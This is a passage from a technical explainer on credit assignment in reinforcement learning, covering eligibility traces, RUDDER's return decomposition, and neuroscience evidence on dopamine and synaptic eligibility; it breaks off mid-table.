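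True online TD(λ), which Harm van Seijen and Richard Sutton introduced in 2014, computes exactly the same weights at a fixed cost per step. It applies to linear value functions, where $V(s) = w \cdot x(s)$ for a list of features $x(s)$ and a list of weights $w$. Writing $x_t$ for $x(s_t)$, the updates are

$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \big(1 - \alpha\gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1}\!\cdot x_t\big)\,x_t$$

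$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t + \alpha\,\big(w_t\!\cdot x_t - w_{t-1}\!\cdot x_t\big)\big(e_t - x_t\big)$$

The first line defines the Dutch trace, which grows by less when the current features already have a large trace. In the one-state example, it approaches 5 from below. After ten steps it is 4.46, and multiplying by the step size of 0.2 gives the required 0.89. The extra term in the second line corrects a mismatch between successive TD errors. The error at step $t-1$ includes $V(s_t)$ computed with the old weights, while the error at step $t$ subtracts $V(s_t)$ computed with the new ones. These two values were equal in the earlier proof because the weights were fixed.

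In the one-state example, the best step size is about 0.15 for the accumulating trace and 1 for the exact method. Van Seijen and colleagues also compared the methods on random Markov processes, data from a prosthetic arm and an Atari game. The true online versions often learned faster and never more slowly. All the versions are equivalent when λ is 0, or when the agent has a table of values and never revisits a state within an episode. The key-and-door task meets the second condition, so an ordinary trace is exact there. Elelimy and White note that nobody has yet extended the true online methods to nonlinear functions such as neural networks.

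### Looking forward without looking ahead

The forward view uses rewards that come after step $t$, but the agent observes those rewards and does not simulate them. It updates the value of step 1 with the door's reward only after it has walked to the door. *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning* (Daley, Machado and White, 2024) calls the forward view "acausal" because no agent can apply it at the moment of acting. A λ-return covers only situations the agent has already been through, so using one is not planning.

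Computing λ-returns does not by itself require planning, because the equivalent backward view uses only a record of past states and the latest TD error. The two views organize the same calculation differently. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy gradient algorithm, takes the forward view. It records a stretch of experience, often 2,048 steps, and then computes the λ-return error for each step. When a PPO agent acts, its policy network turns the current state into action probabilities. An agent could also compute λ-returns over moves predicted by a model, and it would then be planning because it uses the model's predictions, not because it averages returns.

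### Credit by recency

In the key-and-door task, the door's TD error reaches step 1 with a weight of $(\gamma\lambda)^{100}$. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, that is about 0.00001, so the 10 points at the door count for about 0.0001 at the step that earned them. The last apple step, which had no effect on the door, receives a weight of 0.89.

If the agent can tell whether it holds the key, this does less damage than it seems to, because the values of the intermediate states also pass the reward back, now in stretches of about nine steps, since $1/(1-\gamma\lambda) \approx 9$. But suppose the key is in a closed bag, so that the orchard looks the same with or without it. The intermediate states then have the same values in both cases, so only the trace connects the key to the door. The table below shows what the agent can learn in that case. The noise is the standard deviation that the apples add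 to the update at step 1 once their average value is known, and the last column applies the earlier test that the gap should be two standard errors.

| λ (with γ = 0.99) | Trace after 100 steps | Learned advantage of the key | Noise from apples | Episodes of each choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 4.9 | about 20 billion |
| 0.99 | 0.13 | 1.3 | 12 | about 670 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 3.7 | 16 | about 160 |

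Lowering λ reduces the noise from the apples, but it reduces the credit for the key much faster. At λ = 1, TD(λ) becomes Monte Carlo learning, with all its noise. No value in between helps, because the trace distinguishes the apple steps from the key step only by their distance from the reward. In *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (Zhao, 2020), the agent learns a separate λ for each state, which reduced errors in small prediction tasks. In the orchard, though, any λ that preserves the key's trace also preserves the noise. The return-decomposition method RUDDER is motivated by a proof that, when values do carry the credit, TD learning corrects its bias exponentially slowly as the delay grows.

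Traces give an action more credit the closer it is to a reward, an assumption Daley and colleagues call the recency heuristic. The psychologist A. Harry Klopf, whose work inspired traces, proposed in 1972 that a neuron stays eligible to learn for a short time after it fires, with eligibility rising to a peak before it falls. A designer might use such a curve to build in a known delay, for instance by giving the key step credit only for what happens a hundred steps later.

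TD learning can diverge when the trace gives a state more credit as the delay grows. Daley and colleagues show this with two states and no rewards, where the agent stays put with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6, and each state is updated using the TD error from one step later. With γ = 0.9, the values diverge unless they start equal. If the values are 1 and −1, the first state's own TD error averages −1.18, which would correctly pull its value down, and the second state's averages +1.18. Because the agent usually switches, the error one step later usually belongs to the other state, so the average push on the first state is upward. They trace the divergence to negative weights on some of the $n$-step returns, which appear whenever credit rises with delay. They also prove that any estimator whose credit never rises with delay converges to the correct values. Recency is a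 poor guide to cause in the key task, but TD learning depends on it for stability, so an agent that needs to credit causes must find them some other way than by reshaping the trace.

### Crediting paths the agent did not take

An ordinary trace credits only the states the agent visited in the current episode. Suppose a room holds a key and a spare key, and the agent picks up the first and finds an unexpected reward behind the door. TD(λ) raises the value of taking the first key and leaves the value of the spare as it was. van Hasselt, Madjiheurem and colleagues (2020), in *Expected Eligibility Traces*, use this example to motivate a different trace, the average of all the traces the agent has had on reaching a given state:

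$$z(s) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,e_t \mid s_t = s\,]$$

The agent learns $z$ by moving $z(s_t)$ a little towards the actual trace $e_t$ on each visit. It then uses $z(s_t)$ in place of $e_t$ to update the values, so states that usually come before $s_t$ receive credit even if the agent did not pass through them this time.

If the state contains everything about the past that matters for the future, the next TD error does not depend on the route the agent took. Averaging the trace over routes therefore leaves the average update unchanged and cannot increase its variance. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove this for any kind of trace, and show that the variance falls wherever different routes lead to the same state. In one of their tests, an agent wandered at random through a grid and received its first reward in the seventh episode. One-step TD learning changed the value of one state, TD(λ) changed the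 values of states on that episode's path, and expected traces also changed those on the paths of the six earlier, unrewarded episodes. In another test, the agent entered one of several parallel corridors that met again before the reward. As the number of corridors rose towards 128, the error grew quickly with TD(λ) and more slowly with expected traces. Expected traces also sped up learning on the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

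The expected trace is similar to a backward model but covers more than one step. It adds up the whole chain of likely predecessors, with the decay already applied, so a single update reaches all of them. Van Hasselt and colleagues show that an agent can learn it from single transitions with a Bellman equation that runs backwards in time. For a table of $n$ states it takes $n^2$ numbers, the same order of memory as a model. Like a backward model, it goes out of date when the policy changes, and in the Atari experiments the agent had to learn it quickly to keep up with those changes.

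Yet the expected trace would not help an agent choose by looking ahead, because it averages over the actions the policy took and does not show where an untried action would lead. It also does not help with the key-and-door task. If the agent can see the key, only one route leads to each state, so the expected trace equals the ordinary one. If the key is in the closed bag, the average at the door includes episodes with and without it, so taking the key and leaving it receive equal credit, and the agent would never learn to prefer taking it. Van Hasselt and colleagues guard against such failures with a parameter that mixes the expected trace with the actual one.

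### Traces in deep networks

Traces played little part in deep reinforcement learning for years. Experience replay, which DQN and its successors use, breaks up the sequence of transitions that a trace needs, and many researchers believed that traces did not work with neural networks. Interest returned with streaming algorithms, which learn from each transition as it arrives and then discard it.

Streaming algorithms first had to become stable. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) cut the buffers of standard algorithms to a single transition and tested them on 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks. They performed close to random overall, even with the best of 30 settings chosen for each task. Classical streaming algorithms with deep networks also performed close to random. The paper's remedy, a set of methods called Stream-X, keeps the classical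 trace update and adds three safeguards: it rescales observations and rewards, stabilises the activity inside the network, and limits the size of each weight change. With one fixed configuration per algorithm, Stream-X often matched algorithms that use large buffers. One version learned Pong from pixels on a small microcontroller. Since the classical algorithms failed with the same form of update, the improvement came mostly from the safeguards, not the traces.

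A second source of instability is that ordinary TD updates ignore how changing a state's value also changes the target. This can make a shared weight grow without limit, as in the earlier example of two states with features 1 and 2. Gradient TD methods account for this effect using a second network that learns to predict the TD error. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley et al., 2025) extends these methods to λ-returns, derives both views, and proves that they agree when the weights are fixed. A version of PPO with the forward-view update did clearly better than ordinary PPO on two of four simulated walking and running tasks and about as well on the other two. The backward-view algorithm, QRC(λ), beat Stream-Q on all five games of MinAtar, a simplified set of Atari games.

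Exploration limits QRC(λ)'s ability to assign credit over long delays. The algorithm learns the values of the greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimated value. When the agent explores by taking a different action, what follows is weak evidence about the greedy policy, so the algorithm resets its traces to zero. If an agent explored on 1% of its steps, a trace would survive 100 steps about 37% of the time. At 5%, it would survive less than 1% of the time.

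Two papers from 2026 address how to set the step size. In *Intentional Updates for Streaming Reinforcement Learning*, Sharifnassab, Elsayed and colleagues (2026) first decide how much an update should change the agent's recent predictions, then solve for the step size that produces that change. On a simulated humanoid, their agent reached a return of 6,227, compared with 4,920 for the Stream-X agent. Elelimy and White show that a step size that varies over time must be included in the trace for the update to match the forward view. They also prove that Adam allows no exact backward view, because its step size depends on TD errors that have not happened yet. Their replacement sets the step size from the gradients of the value function alone. With it, trace-based agents matched or beat PPO on most of seven control tasks, though PPO did better on the two-legged Walker2d.

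Those agents used λ = 0.8, at which a trace falls to about 1% of its size in 20 steps even without discounting. The simulated walking tasks also give a reward at every step, so good results on them show little about delays of a hundred steps. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (Farr, Reddi and colleagues, 2026) varies the delay. Its agent sees a signal at the start of an episode, then receives uninformative observations, and at the end gets a reward for repeating the signal. The agent combines an eligibility trace with a second running record, which tracks how each weight has affected the network's memory. Agents without that record failed at delays longer than 16 steps. The full agent stayed near the maximum up to 48 steps and got worse from there to 64. The agent has to remember the signal across the delay, but it does not have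 to work out which of many earlier actions earned the reward, because the reward immediately follows the final action.

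## Eligibility traces at synapses

Klopf proposed eligibility as a hypothesis about neurons, but neuroscientists have measured it in mammals on the scale of seconds only since about 2014. Neurons connect at synapses, and much of learning consists of changes in how strongly one neuron's signal affects the next. In the classical account, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse strengthens when the neurons on both sides are active within a few hundredths of a second of each other. A reward that comes a second after an action would therefore be too late to affect the synapse.

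A three-factor rule closes that gap. Joint activity on the two sides of a synapse sets a temporary flag, and the synapse changes strength only if a third signal, such as a burst of the chemical dopamine, arrives before the flag fades. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, write the rule as two equations:

$$\frac{d e_{ij}}{dt} = \eta\, f(x_j)\, g(y_i) - \frac{e_{ij}}{\tau_e}, \qquad \frac{d w_{ij}}{dt} = e_{ij}\, M(t)$$

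Here $x_j$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y_i$ is the state of the receiving neuron (its voltage, for example), and $f$ and $g$ are functions that may differ between types of neuron. The flag $e_{ij}$ rises only when both factors are present, and it decays with time constant $\tau_e$. The strength $w_{ij}$ changes in proportion to the flag and to the third factor $M(t)$, and it falls if $M(t)$ is negative. Each term has a counterpart in TD(λ):

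| At the synapse | In TD(λ) |
|---|---|
| Strength $w_{ij}$ | Stored value or network weight |
| Joint activity $f(x_j)\,g(y_i)$ | The 1 added to the trace of the current state |
| Flag $e_{ij}$ | Trace $e$ |
| Decay over a time step, $\exp(-\Delta t/\tau_e)$ | Decay factor $\gamma\lambda$ |
| Third factor $M(t)$ | TD error $\delta_t$ |
| Learning rate $\eta$ | Step size $\alpha$ |

The match is closest for the version of TD(λ) that learns action values. In these models, the synapse connects a neuron that represents the animal's situation to one that starts an action, so the flag marks a state-action pair. The third factor also resembles the TD error because dopamine neurons branch across large areas of the brain, so many synapses receive the same signal, just as one TD error updates every state with a trace. Only the flagged synapses respond, and over many trials only those whose flags regularly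 precede reward keep getting stronger. The brain would therefore face the same noise as the agent in the orchard, where unrelated rewards hide the effect of the key.

To show how long an eligibility trace should last, Gerstner and colleagues imagine a baby who grasps at a bottle and succeeds on the third try, with each try taking about a second. If the trace lasted much less than a second, it would be gone before the milk arrived. If it lasted much longer, the milk would reinforce the two failed movements almost as strongly as the successful one. Theorists had therefore assumed a trace lasting between 0.2 and 2 seconds, years before anyone could measure it.

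### How long the flag lasts

Sho Yagishita and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in neurons of the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum that receives dopamine and helps select actions. According to Gerstner and colleagues, Yagishita's team released the transmitter glutamate at a single spine, the small bump on a neuron that carries a synapse, and followed each release with three spikes in the receiving neuron. They repeated this pairing ten times in one second, triggered dopamine release with light at various times, and measured whether the spine had grown after 15 rounds. The spine grew most when the dopamine began during the pairings. Dopamine that began a second before the pairings had no effect, just as a reward in TD(λ) gives no credit to a state the agent has yet to visit.

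Kaiwen He and colleagues (2015) ran similar experiments on slices of visual and frontal cortex and found two kinds of eligibility trace. When the sending neuron fired first, the pairing left a trace that noradrenaline converted into strengthening of the synapse. The reverse order left a shorter-lived trace that serotonin converted into weakening. In one version, each trial used a single input pulse and four spikes, which is closer to natural activity than long trains of pairings.

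Brzosko, Schultz and Paulsen (2015), in *Retroactive modulation of spike timing-dependent plasticity by dopamine*, worked with slices of mouse hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. They paired the neurons' activity in the order that normally weakens a synapse. Without dopamine, responses fell to between 60% and 75% of their starting size. When dopamine began within a minute of the last pairing, they rose to 169%. After a ten-minute delay, dopamine only cancelled the weakening, and after thirty minutes it had no effect. Dopamine without any pairing did not strengthen the synapse.

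The one-minute window is less precise than it looks, because the pairings took eight minutes and dopamine then flowed over the slice for ten minutes or more. Gerstner and colleagues suspect that this process serves more to stabilise memories than to assign credit for actions.

| Site | Third signal | Works at a delay of | Fails at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striatum | Dopamine | 0 to 1 second | 4 seconds |
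| Cortex, strengthening | Noradrenaline | up to 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Cortex, weakening | Serotonin | up to 2.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Hippocampus, Brzosko and colleagues | Dopamine | up to 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Hippocampus, Bittner and colleagues | Plateau potential | about 2 seconds either way | fades over a few seconds |

The last row comes from Katie Bittner and colleagues (2017), who studied place cells, hippocampal neurons that fire when an animal is at a particular location. A plateau potential, a long electrical event in the receiving neuron, can give a cell a new location in a single pass. In slices, they stimulated the inputs briefly and triggered a plateau up to two seconds before or after. Five pairings roughly doubled the strength of the synapses. This effect, usually called *behavioral time-scale plasticity*, also appears in moving animals. *Entorhinal cortex directs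 learning-related changes in CA1 representations* (2022) found that silent cells in running mice acquired their locations within one lap, and that each cell then fired before the place where its plateau had occurred.

Researchers dispute whether this counts as a three-factor rule. Gerstner and colleagues interpret the plateau as the third factor, acting on a flag set jointly by the input and the receiving neuron's voltage. Cone and Shouval, in *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* (2021), argue that the input alone sets the flag, which leaves two factors. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on the synapse's current strength, with weak inputs growing stronger and strong ones weaker. TD(λ) has no equivalent of this dependence. A plateau also need not signal reward, so the hippocampal result shows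 that synapses can link events seconds apart, but not that they do so to assign credit for reward.

### From seconds to hours

If each step of the key-and-door task took a tenth of a second, the orchard would last about ten seconds, and a flag with a time constant of one second would shrink to about 0.00005 of its size by the time the door opened. If the orchard lasted a minute, even a flag with a time constant of five seconds would shrink to about 0.000006 of its size. Yet rats, pigeons, monkeys and people can all learn from rewards that come later than the striatal window allows, as Brzosko and colleagues point out.

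Some synapses do hold a flag for about an hour. In hippocampal slices, this longer flag, called a synaptic tag, marks recently strengthened synapses, which keep their new strength if a signal such as dopamine triggers the production of new proteins. But an hour-long flag would credit everything the animal had done in that hour, as a trace with λ = 1 does, so the brain needs something more selective to learn from late rewards.

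A chain of cues is one possible way to bridge a longer delay. If a tone comes a second before a light, and the light a second before food, the light first acquires value from the food, and the tone then acquires value from the light. Each link is short enough for a flag that lasts one second. One-step TD learning passes the value of the door's reward back in the same way. The chain breaks wherever the animal has no sign of what it did earlier, as in the version of the key task with the closed bag. Persistent neural activity could fill that gap by holding the memory of having the key until the animal reaches the door.

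Other proposals rely on reactivating past experiences. In replay, the brain runs through earlier experiences during rest or sleep, so a cue and a reward that were far apart can occur close together, and the repetition could serve as extra practice. In episodic recall, the outcome brings back one particular event. Someone who falls ill hours after a meal thinks of the oysters, and the learning signal arrives while that memory is active. Hung and colleagues built an agent on this idea, Temporal Value Transport, which sends value directly from the door to the remembered key.

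The chain of cues has had its most direct test in mice, and the results went against it. Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, trained mice on a first cue, then a second cue, then sugar water. If value moves back link by link, dopamine should respond to the second cue before it responds to the first, but the two responses grew together. The researchers also suppressed dopamine from the second cue until the reward, which should have kept the first cue from acquiring value, but every mouse learned the task. A separate study that year had reported the gradual backward shift that TD learning predicts, so the question remains open, as part of a larger disagreement about what dopamine signals.

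### What dopamine signals

In the standard account, dopamine signals the TD error. Recordings by Wolfram Schultz and others from the 1990s onwards show dopamine neurons responding to an unexpected reward. Once a cue reliably predicts the reward, they respond to the cue instead, and their activity dips if the reward fails to arrive. If the third factor is the TD error, synapses in the striatum come close to implementing TD(λ).

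Jeong and colleagues propose instead that animals look back when something important happens and ask what came before it. Their model, ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations), learns how often a reward was preceded by a given cue, compared with how often the cue would have been present by chance. It then works out the forward prediction with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{cue} \to \text{reward}) = P(\text{cue} \leftarrow \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}$$

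If a cue occurs 100 times and precedes all ten rewards, the backward probability is 1 and the forward probability is 1 × 10/100, or 10%. In this account, a burst of dopamine marks an event whose causes are worth learning. The model still depends on a trace. Its equations in *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) compare a decaying record of the cue at the moment of reward with the average level of that record.

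The 2022 paper reports eleven tests on which the two accounts differ, and all eleven favour ANCCR. In one, mice with no experience of the laboratory received drops of sugar water at random, about every 12 seconds. Their dopamine response grew in every mouse, whereas a TD error should have been largest for the first drops and then shrunk a little as the mice came to expect sugar. In another, the researchers lengthened a familiar delay between cue and reward from three seconds to nine, and saw no dip in dopamine when the reward failed to appear at three. But they concede that TD learning might fit these data if the animal's states were described differently, since the theory doesn't limit what those states can be.

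The main reply starts from that concession. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025) trained mice to associate odour A with water, which followed it three times in four. One group then received extra water without warning, and another received the same extra water after a new odour. The backward probability is the same for both groups, because odour A now precedes only half the rewards in each. Yet licking in response to odour A fell only in the first group, and the dopamine response fell much more in that group than in the second.

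TD learning can explain this if the wait between odours has a value of its own. The dopamine response to odour A then reflects the rise in value from waiting to smelling it, and unannounced water makes that rise smaller by making the wait more valuable. With announced water, the new odour takes most of the credit. The explanation depends on how the model describes the wait. A model with no states for the wait predicts no change in either group, and one with perfect timing predicts a fall in both. Qian and colleagues also trained recurrent networks with TD learning, and the networks developed states much like those of their best hand-built model, which reduces the suspicion that they chose a convenient description.

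*Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, an essay in The Transmitter, defends the TD error on other grounds. Its author led a 2020 study that suddenly moved mice in virtual reality closer to a reward or further away. Dopamine briefly rose when the mice were moved closer and fell when they were moved away, as a signal of change in value should. The essay disputes a claim by Jeong and colleagues that ANCCR reproduces this result.

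Two 2026 papers from the group that devised ANCCR shift the argument to learning speed and forgetting. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) trained mice to expect sugar water just over a second after a tone. The mice needed 94 pairings to learn with a minute between trials and about nine with ten minutes between them, so the total training time was about the same. This inverse proportion held for gaps from 30 to 600 seconds but broke down at an hour, when mice needed 3.6 trials instead of the predicted 1.3. When only half the tones led to a reward, rewards came half as often and the mice needed about half as many to learn.

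ANCCR implies such a rule because it updates the backward probability only when a reward comes, but updates the rates of cues and rewards continuously. For these estimates to cover the same stretch of the past, each reward must count in proportion to the time since the last one. Standard TD models don't have this property, though one can add it by hand. The half-rewarded result is also a problem for a third view. *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events* (Balsam, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) proposes that learning depends on how much a cue reveals about the timing of reward.

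Replay could be another explanation, since a longer gap leaves more time to rehearse each pairing. Burke and colleagues filled the ten-minute gaps with distracting tones, which should have competed for rehearsal, and the mice still learned in nine trials. This counts against replay that favours frequent events. They accept that replay favouring rewarded events would behave much like ANCCR, and could even be how the brain implements it. The experiment also doesn't show how mice would learn across a delay of minutes, because the delay between tone and reward was always short.

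Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) tested what erases a learned association between a cue and a reward in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*. Mice that hear a cue repeatedly without its reward stop licking, but they relearn within a few trials once the reward returns, so the memory must have survived. If a mouse stores how often rewards were preceded by the cue, only rewards that arrive without the cue can erase that memory. The researchers gave some mice rewards after a different tone while the original tone went unrewarded. These mice relearned the original tone as slowly as they had first learned it, and 40% never relearned it. When the researchers suppressed dopamine at the rewards that followed the different tone, the memory survived.

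One prediction-error model fit the basic result by assuming that the mice assign the unrewarded trials to a separate context. But the memory also disappeared when the other rewards came more than two days after the mice had stopped responding, and by then a separate context should have protected it. This is the strongest evidence so far that some learning works backwards from the reward. Backward learning doesn't explain the teleport result or the difference between announced and unannounced water, and a TD error remains the better explanation for those.

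The dispute matters for planning because TD learning stores a number for how good a situation is, while ANCCR stores which events tend to precede others. That information is part of a world model, and Jeong and colleagues describe the result as a map of causal associations.

### Habits and planning in the same animal

The classic evidence on whether animals that learn from stored credit stop planning comes from experiments in which a food loses its appeal after training. Sutton and Barto describe one by Christopher Adams, published in 1982, in which rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Away from the lever, Adams then made the pellets unpleasant by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. He later tested whether the rats still pressed the lever when no pellets came. Rats that had made 100 rewarded presses in training pressed much less, so they evidently connected the lever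 with the pellet and the pellet with its new value. Rats that had made 500 rewarded presses kept pressing. They acted on a value learned earlier, like the agent that went on valuing state A after B had stopped giving reward.

This is the closest that animals come to showing substitution. In a setting that never changes, long practice shifts control of one response from prediction to habit. The experiment did not test whether the overtrained rats could still plan in other situations.

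The standard test in people is the two-step task. A first choice leads to one of two screens, 70% of the time to the one associated with that choice and otherwise to the other. A second choice on that screen may pay money. Suppose someone chooses the left option, lands on the screen that usually follows the right option, and wins. A learner that credits actions through an eligibility trace will choose left again. A planner who knows the odds will switch to the right, because that choice is more likely to lead back to the winning screen. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (2011), Nathaniel Daw and colleagues found signs of both strategies in people's choices and in the activity of the striatum.

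Later work weakens the case that people mix planning with trace learning. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare, in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), gave participants more detailed instructions and found that they chose almost entirely as planners would. They also showed that a pure planner who misunderstands the task can appear to mix the two. So the two-step task shows that people plan even when a stored value would be simpler to use, but it is weaker evidence that they also use trace learning.

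Dopamine is involved in more than habit learning. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) triggered dopamine bursts in rats that were learning which events followed which. The rats learned to associate each cue with the event that followed it, which is the kind of knowledge a planner needs. The cues did not become valuable in themselves, as they would have if dopamine simply added value to whatever came before it.

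Knowledge used for planning can also help assign credit. In Deserno, Moran and colleagues (2021), *Dopamine enhances model-free credit assignment through boosting of retrospective model-based inference*, a hidden random draw sometimes picked one of two options, and participants could infer which option it was only after seeing where it led. They used their knowledge of the task to identify the option, then credited it with the reward. A drug that raises dopamine levels strengthened this effect without directly changing how much people relied on planning or stored values.

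## Return decomposition and RUDDER

Reward redistribution replaces a late reward with earlier rewards that add up to the same total, so the agent receives reward when its prospects change instead of when the outcome arrives. Dopamine neurons shift in a similar way, coming to respond to a cue instead of the reward it predicts. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) worked out where the earlier rewards should go and built an algorithm, RUDDER ("return decomposition for delayed rewards"), that learns to put them there.

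Two results about delay motivate the method. The first is that in TD learning, the door's reward is multiplied by α at every step back before it first changes the value of an earlier step. With α = 0.1, the first change to the value of taking the key is $0.1^{101} \times 10 = 10^{-100}$. Arjona-Medina and colleagues conclude that the number of updates TD learning needs grows exponentially with the delay, but their proof covers only the size of the first change, and later changes are larger. In the key task, where every episode with the key passes through the same states, the value of taking the key rises by half of the door's reward after about 1,000 such episodes, and that number grows only in proportion to the delay. The second result is that in Monte Carlo learning, a random event late in an episode adds noise to the estimate for every earlier state that can lead to it, and the number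 of those states at first grows exponentially with the delay.

### Moving rewards without changing the best policy

Two decision processes are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They must then have the same optimal policies, because an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return. The simplest way to build a return-equivalent process is to divide each episode's return differently among its steps. Even a division that barely helps the agent learn preserves the optimal policies. For example, taking the key would still be the best choice if the door's 10 points arrived at step 57.

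The theorem assumes that the agent does not discount future rewards. With discounting, moving a reward earlier makes it worth more. In the example where the agent loses 4 points for picking up the key, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the door's reward at 3.7 and leaves the key. If a redistribution gave the same 10 points at step 1, that agent would pick up the key. The change helps here, but the guarantee covers only the undiscounted return.

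An older technique, potential-based reward shaping, also preserves the optimal policy. The designer gives each state a score, called its potential, and adds a reward when the agent's potential rises and a penalty when it falls. Unlike RUDDER, which removes the late reward, shaping leaves it in place, so a TD learner must still carry it back through the whole delay.

### Where the reward should go

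To state the result, suppose the whole return arrives at the end of the episode. Any task can take this form if the environment holds back its rewards and adds the running total to the state. Let $Q^\pi$ be the action values in that version. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if, after every state and action, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. They prove that this happens exactly when the expected reward at each step is the difference between consecutive Q-values:

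$$r'_t = Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

One direction of the proof takes a single sum. If the agent receives these differences, the rewards after step $t$ add up to

$$\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \big[Q^\pi(s_k,a_k) - Q^\pi(s_{k-1},a_{k-1})\big] = Q^\pi(s_T,a_T) - Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$$

because everything in between cancels. Seen from step $t$, the average of $Q^\pi(s_T,a_T)$ is $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$, so the expected sum is zero. In the other direction, if nothing more is due on average after step $t$, the rewards up to that step must already add up to the expected return, which is $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$. The reward at step $t$ is then the change in that total.

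In the key-and-door task, an agent that takes the key half the time can expect 252.5 points at the start. Its rewards become:

| Event | Expected return before | Expected return after | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the key | 252.5 | 257.5 | +5 |
| Agent leaves the key | 252.5 | 247.5 | −5 |
| Apple step gives 5 points | $x$ | $x + 2.5$ | +2.5 |
| Apple step gives nothing | $x$ | $x - 2.5$ | −2.5 |
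| Agent reaches the door, with or without the key | $x$ | $x$ | 0 |

The door gets no credit because the agent's expected return already included its reward, or the lack of one. The +5 and −5 are measured from the starting expectation of 252.5. RUDDER's own formula has no prediction before the first step, so it credits step 1 with the whole Q-value, 257.5 or 247.5. The two values differ by 10 either way, and the apples add no noise to this difference.

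After an optimal redistribution, the agent can choose well by comparing immediate rewards. The new Q-value of an action is its average immediate reward, and it differs from the old Q-value by an amount that depends only on the state, so the ranking of actions stays the same. In a game that ends in a win (1) or a loss (0), the new reward is the change in the probability of winning, so a chess move that raises the probability from 50% to 80% earns 0.3. The new rewards depend on the previous state and action as well as the current ones. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general, and that the Bellman equation therefore no longer holds for the redistributed task.

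The right credit for an action also depends on what the agent does later. Suppose that early in training, an agent holding the key opens the door on only one visit in ten. Taking the key then adds 1 point to the expected return, and the other 9 points of credit go to opening the door. As the agent learns to open the door every time, that credit should move back to taking the key. If the credit lags behind the policy, the redistributed rewards still add up to the original return and the best policy stays the same, but part of the reward for taking the key arrives late again.

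### Learning to assign the credit

The formula requires the Q-values of the original task, which the agent doesn't have. RUDDER estimates their differences by learning to predict returns from complete episodes. It uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of earlier steps. At every step the LSTM predicts the return of the whole episode, and the change from one prediction to the next becomes the agent's reward. With no discounting and all reward at the end, this change is also a TD error. But TD learning trains each prediction on the next one, whereas RUDDER trains the LSTM mainly on the episode's actual return.

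Later events explain much of the variation in returns, which makes this regression easier than estimating the value of a choice at step 1. In the orchard, the return is 5 points for each apple plus 10 for the key. A linear predictor given the number of apples and whether the agent took the key could find both weights from two episodes, one with the key and one without. Monte Carlo learning needed about a hundred. An LSTM that has to learn from images that apples and keys matter will need far more than two episodes, but it can learn to attribute the apples' points to the apples.

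Arjona-Medina and colleagues report that they first tried to use an LSTM as an ordinary value function, which failed. In one of their tasks, its early predictions were still too inaccurate to serve as values when RUDDER had already solved the task. Prediction errors at the end of the episode, when little is left to chance, had trained the network to store the decisive early event, so its prediction jumped whenever that event occurred. Consecutive predictions also rely on nearly the same memory and share most of their errors, which cancel when RUDDER subtracts one prediction from the next.

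If the agent can see at the door that it holds the key, the LSTM can predict the return from the last state alone and never learn to detect the step where the agent took the key. The credit would then go to the door again. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the explaining-away problem, and they address it by feeding the network the differences between consecutive states and actions. The key shows up in these differences only at the step where the agent takes it, so the network must remember that step to predict the return. Two smaller training objectives move the credit even earlier by requiring the LSTM to predict the return at every step and to predict its own output ten steps ahead.

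The same property helps when the key is in the closed bag, where an eligibility trace with λ = 0.9 needed billions of episodes. The LSTM's memory can span the delay, and the policy needs no memory because its only real decision comes at step 1.

High returns are rare early in training, so RUDDER keeps a "lessons buffer" of up to 128 stretches of experience. It favours those with returns that are far from average or that the LSTM predicts badly, and replays the badly predicted ones most often. At the end of each episode, RUDDER adds a final reward equal to the actual return minus the rewards already given. This makes the total reward exactly equal the actual return, so a poor predictor can slow learning but cannot change which policy is optimal.

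### Three small tasks and a tree search

Arjona-Medina and colleagues built three tasks to expose weaknesses in the older methods. In The Choice, only the first action matters, and random events then add to or subtract from a total that the agent receives at the end, as in the orchard. In Trace-Back, the agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Starting with up and then right loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other start earns 50 immediately and nothing later. The table gives the average number of episodes each method needed to solve the task.

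| Task and method | Delay 10 | Delay 20 |
|---|---|---|
| The Choice: RUDDER | 3,520 | 3,814 |
| The Choice: Monte Carlo | 10,921 | 22,911 |
| The Choice: Q-learning with traces | 66,141 | 171,572 |
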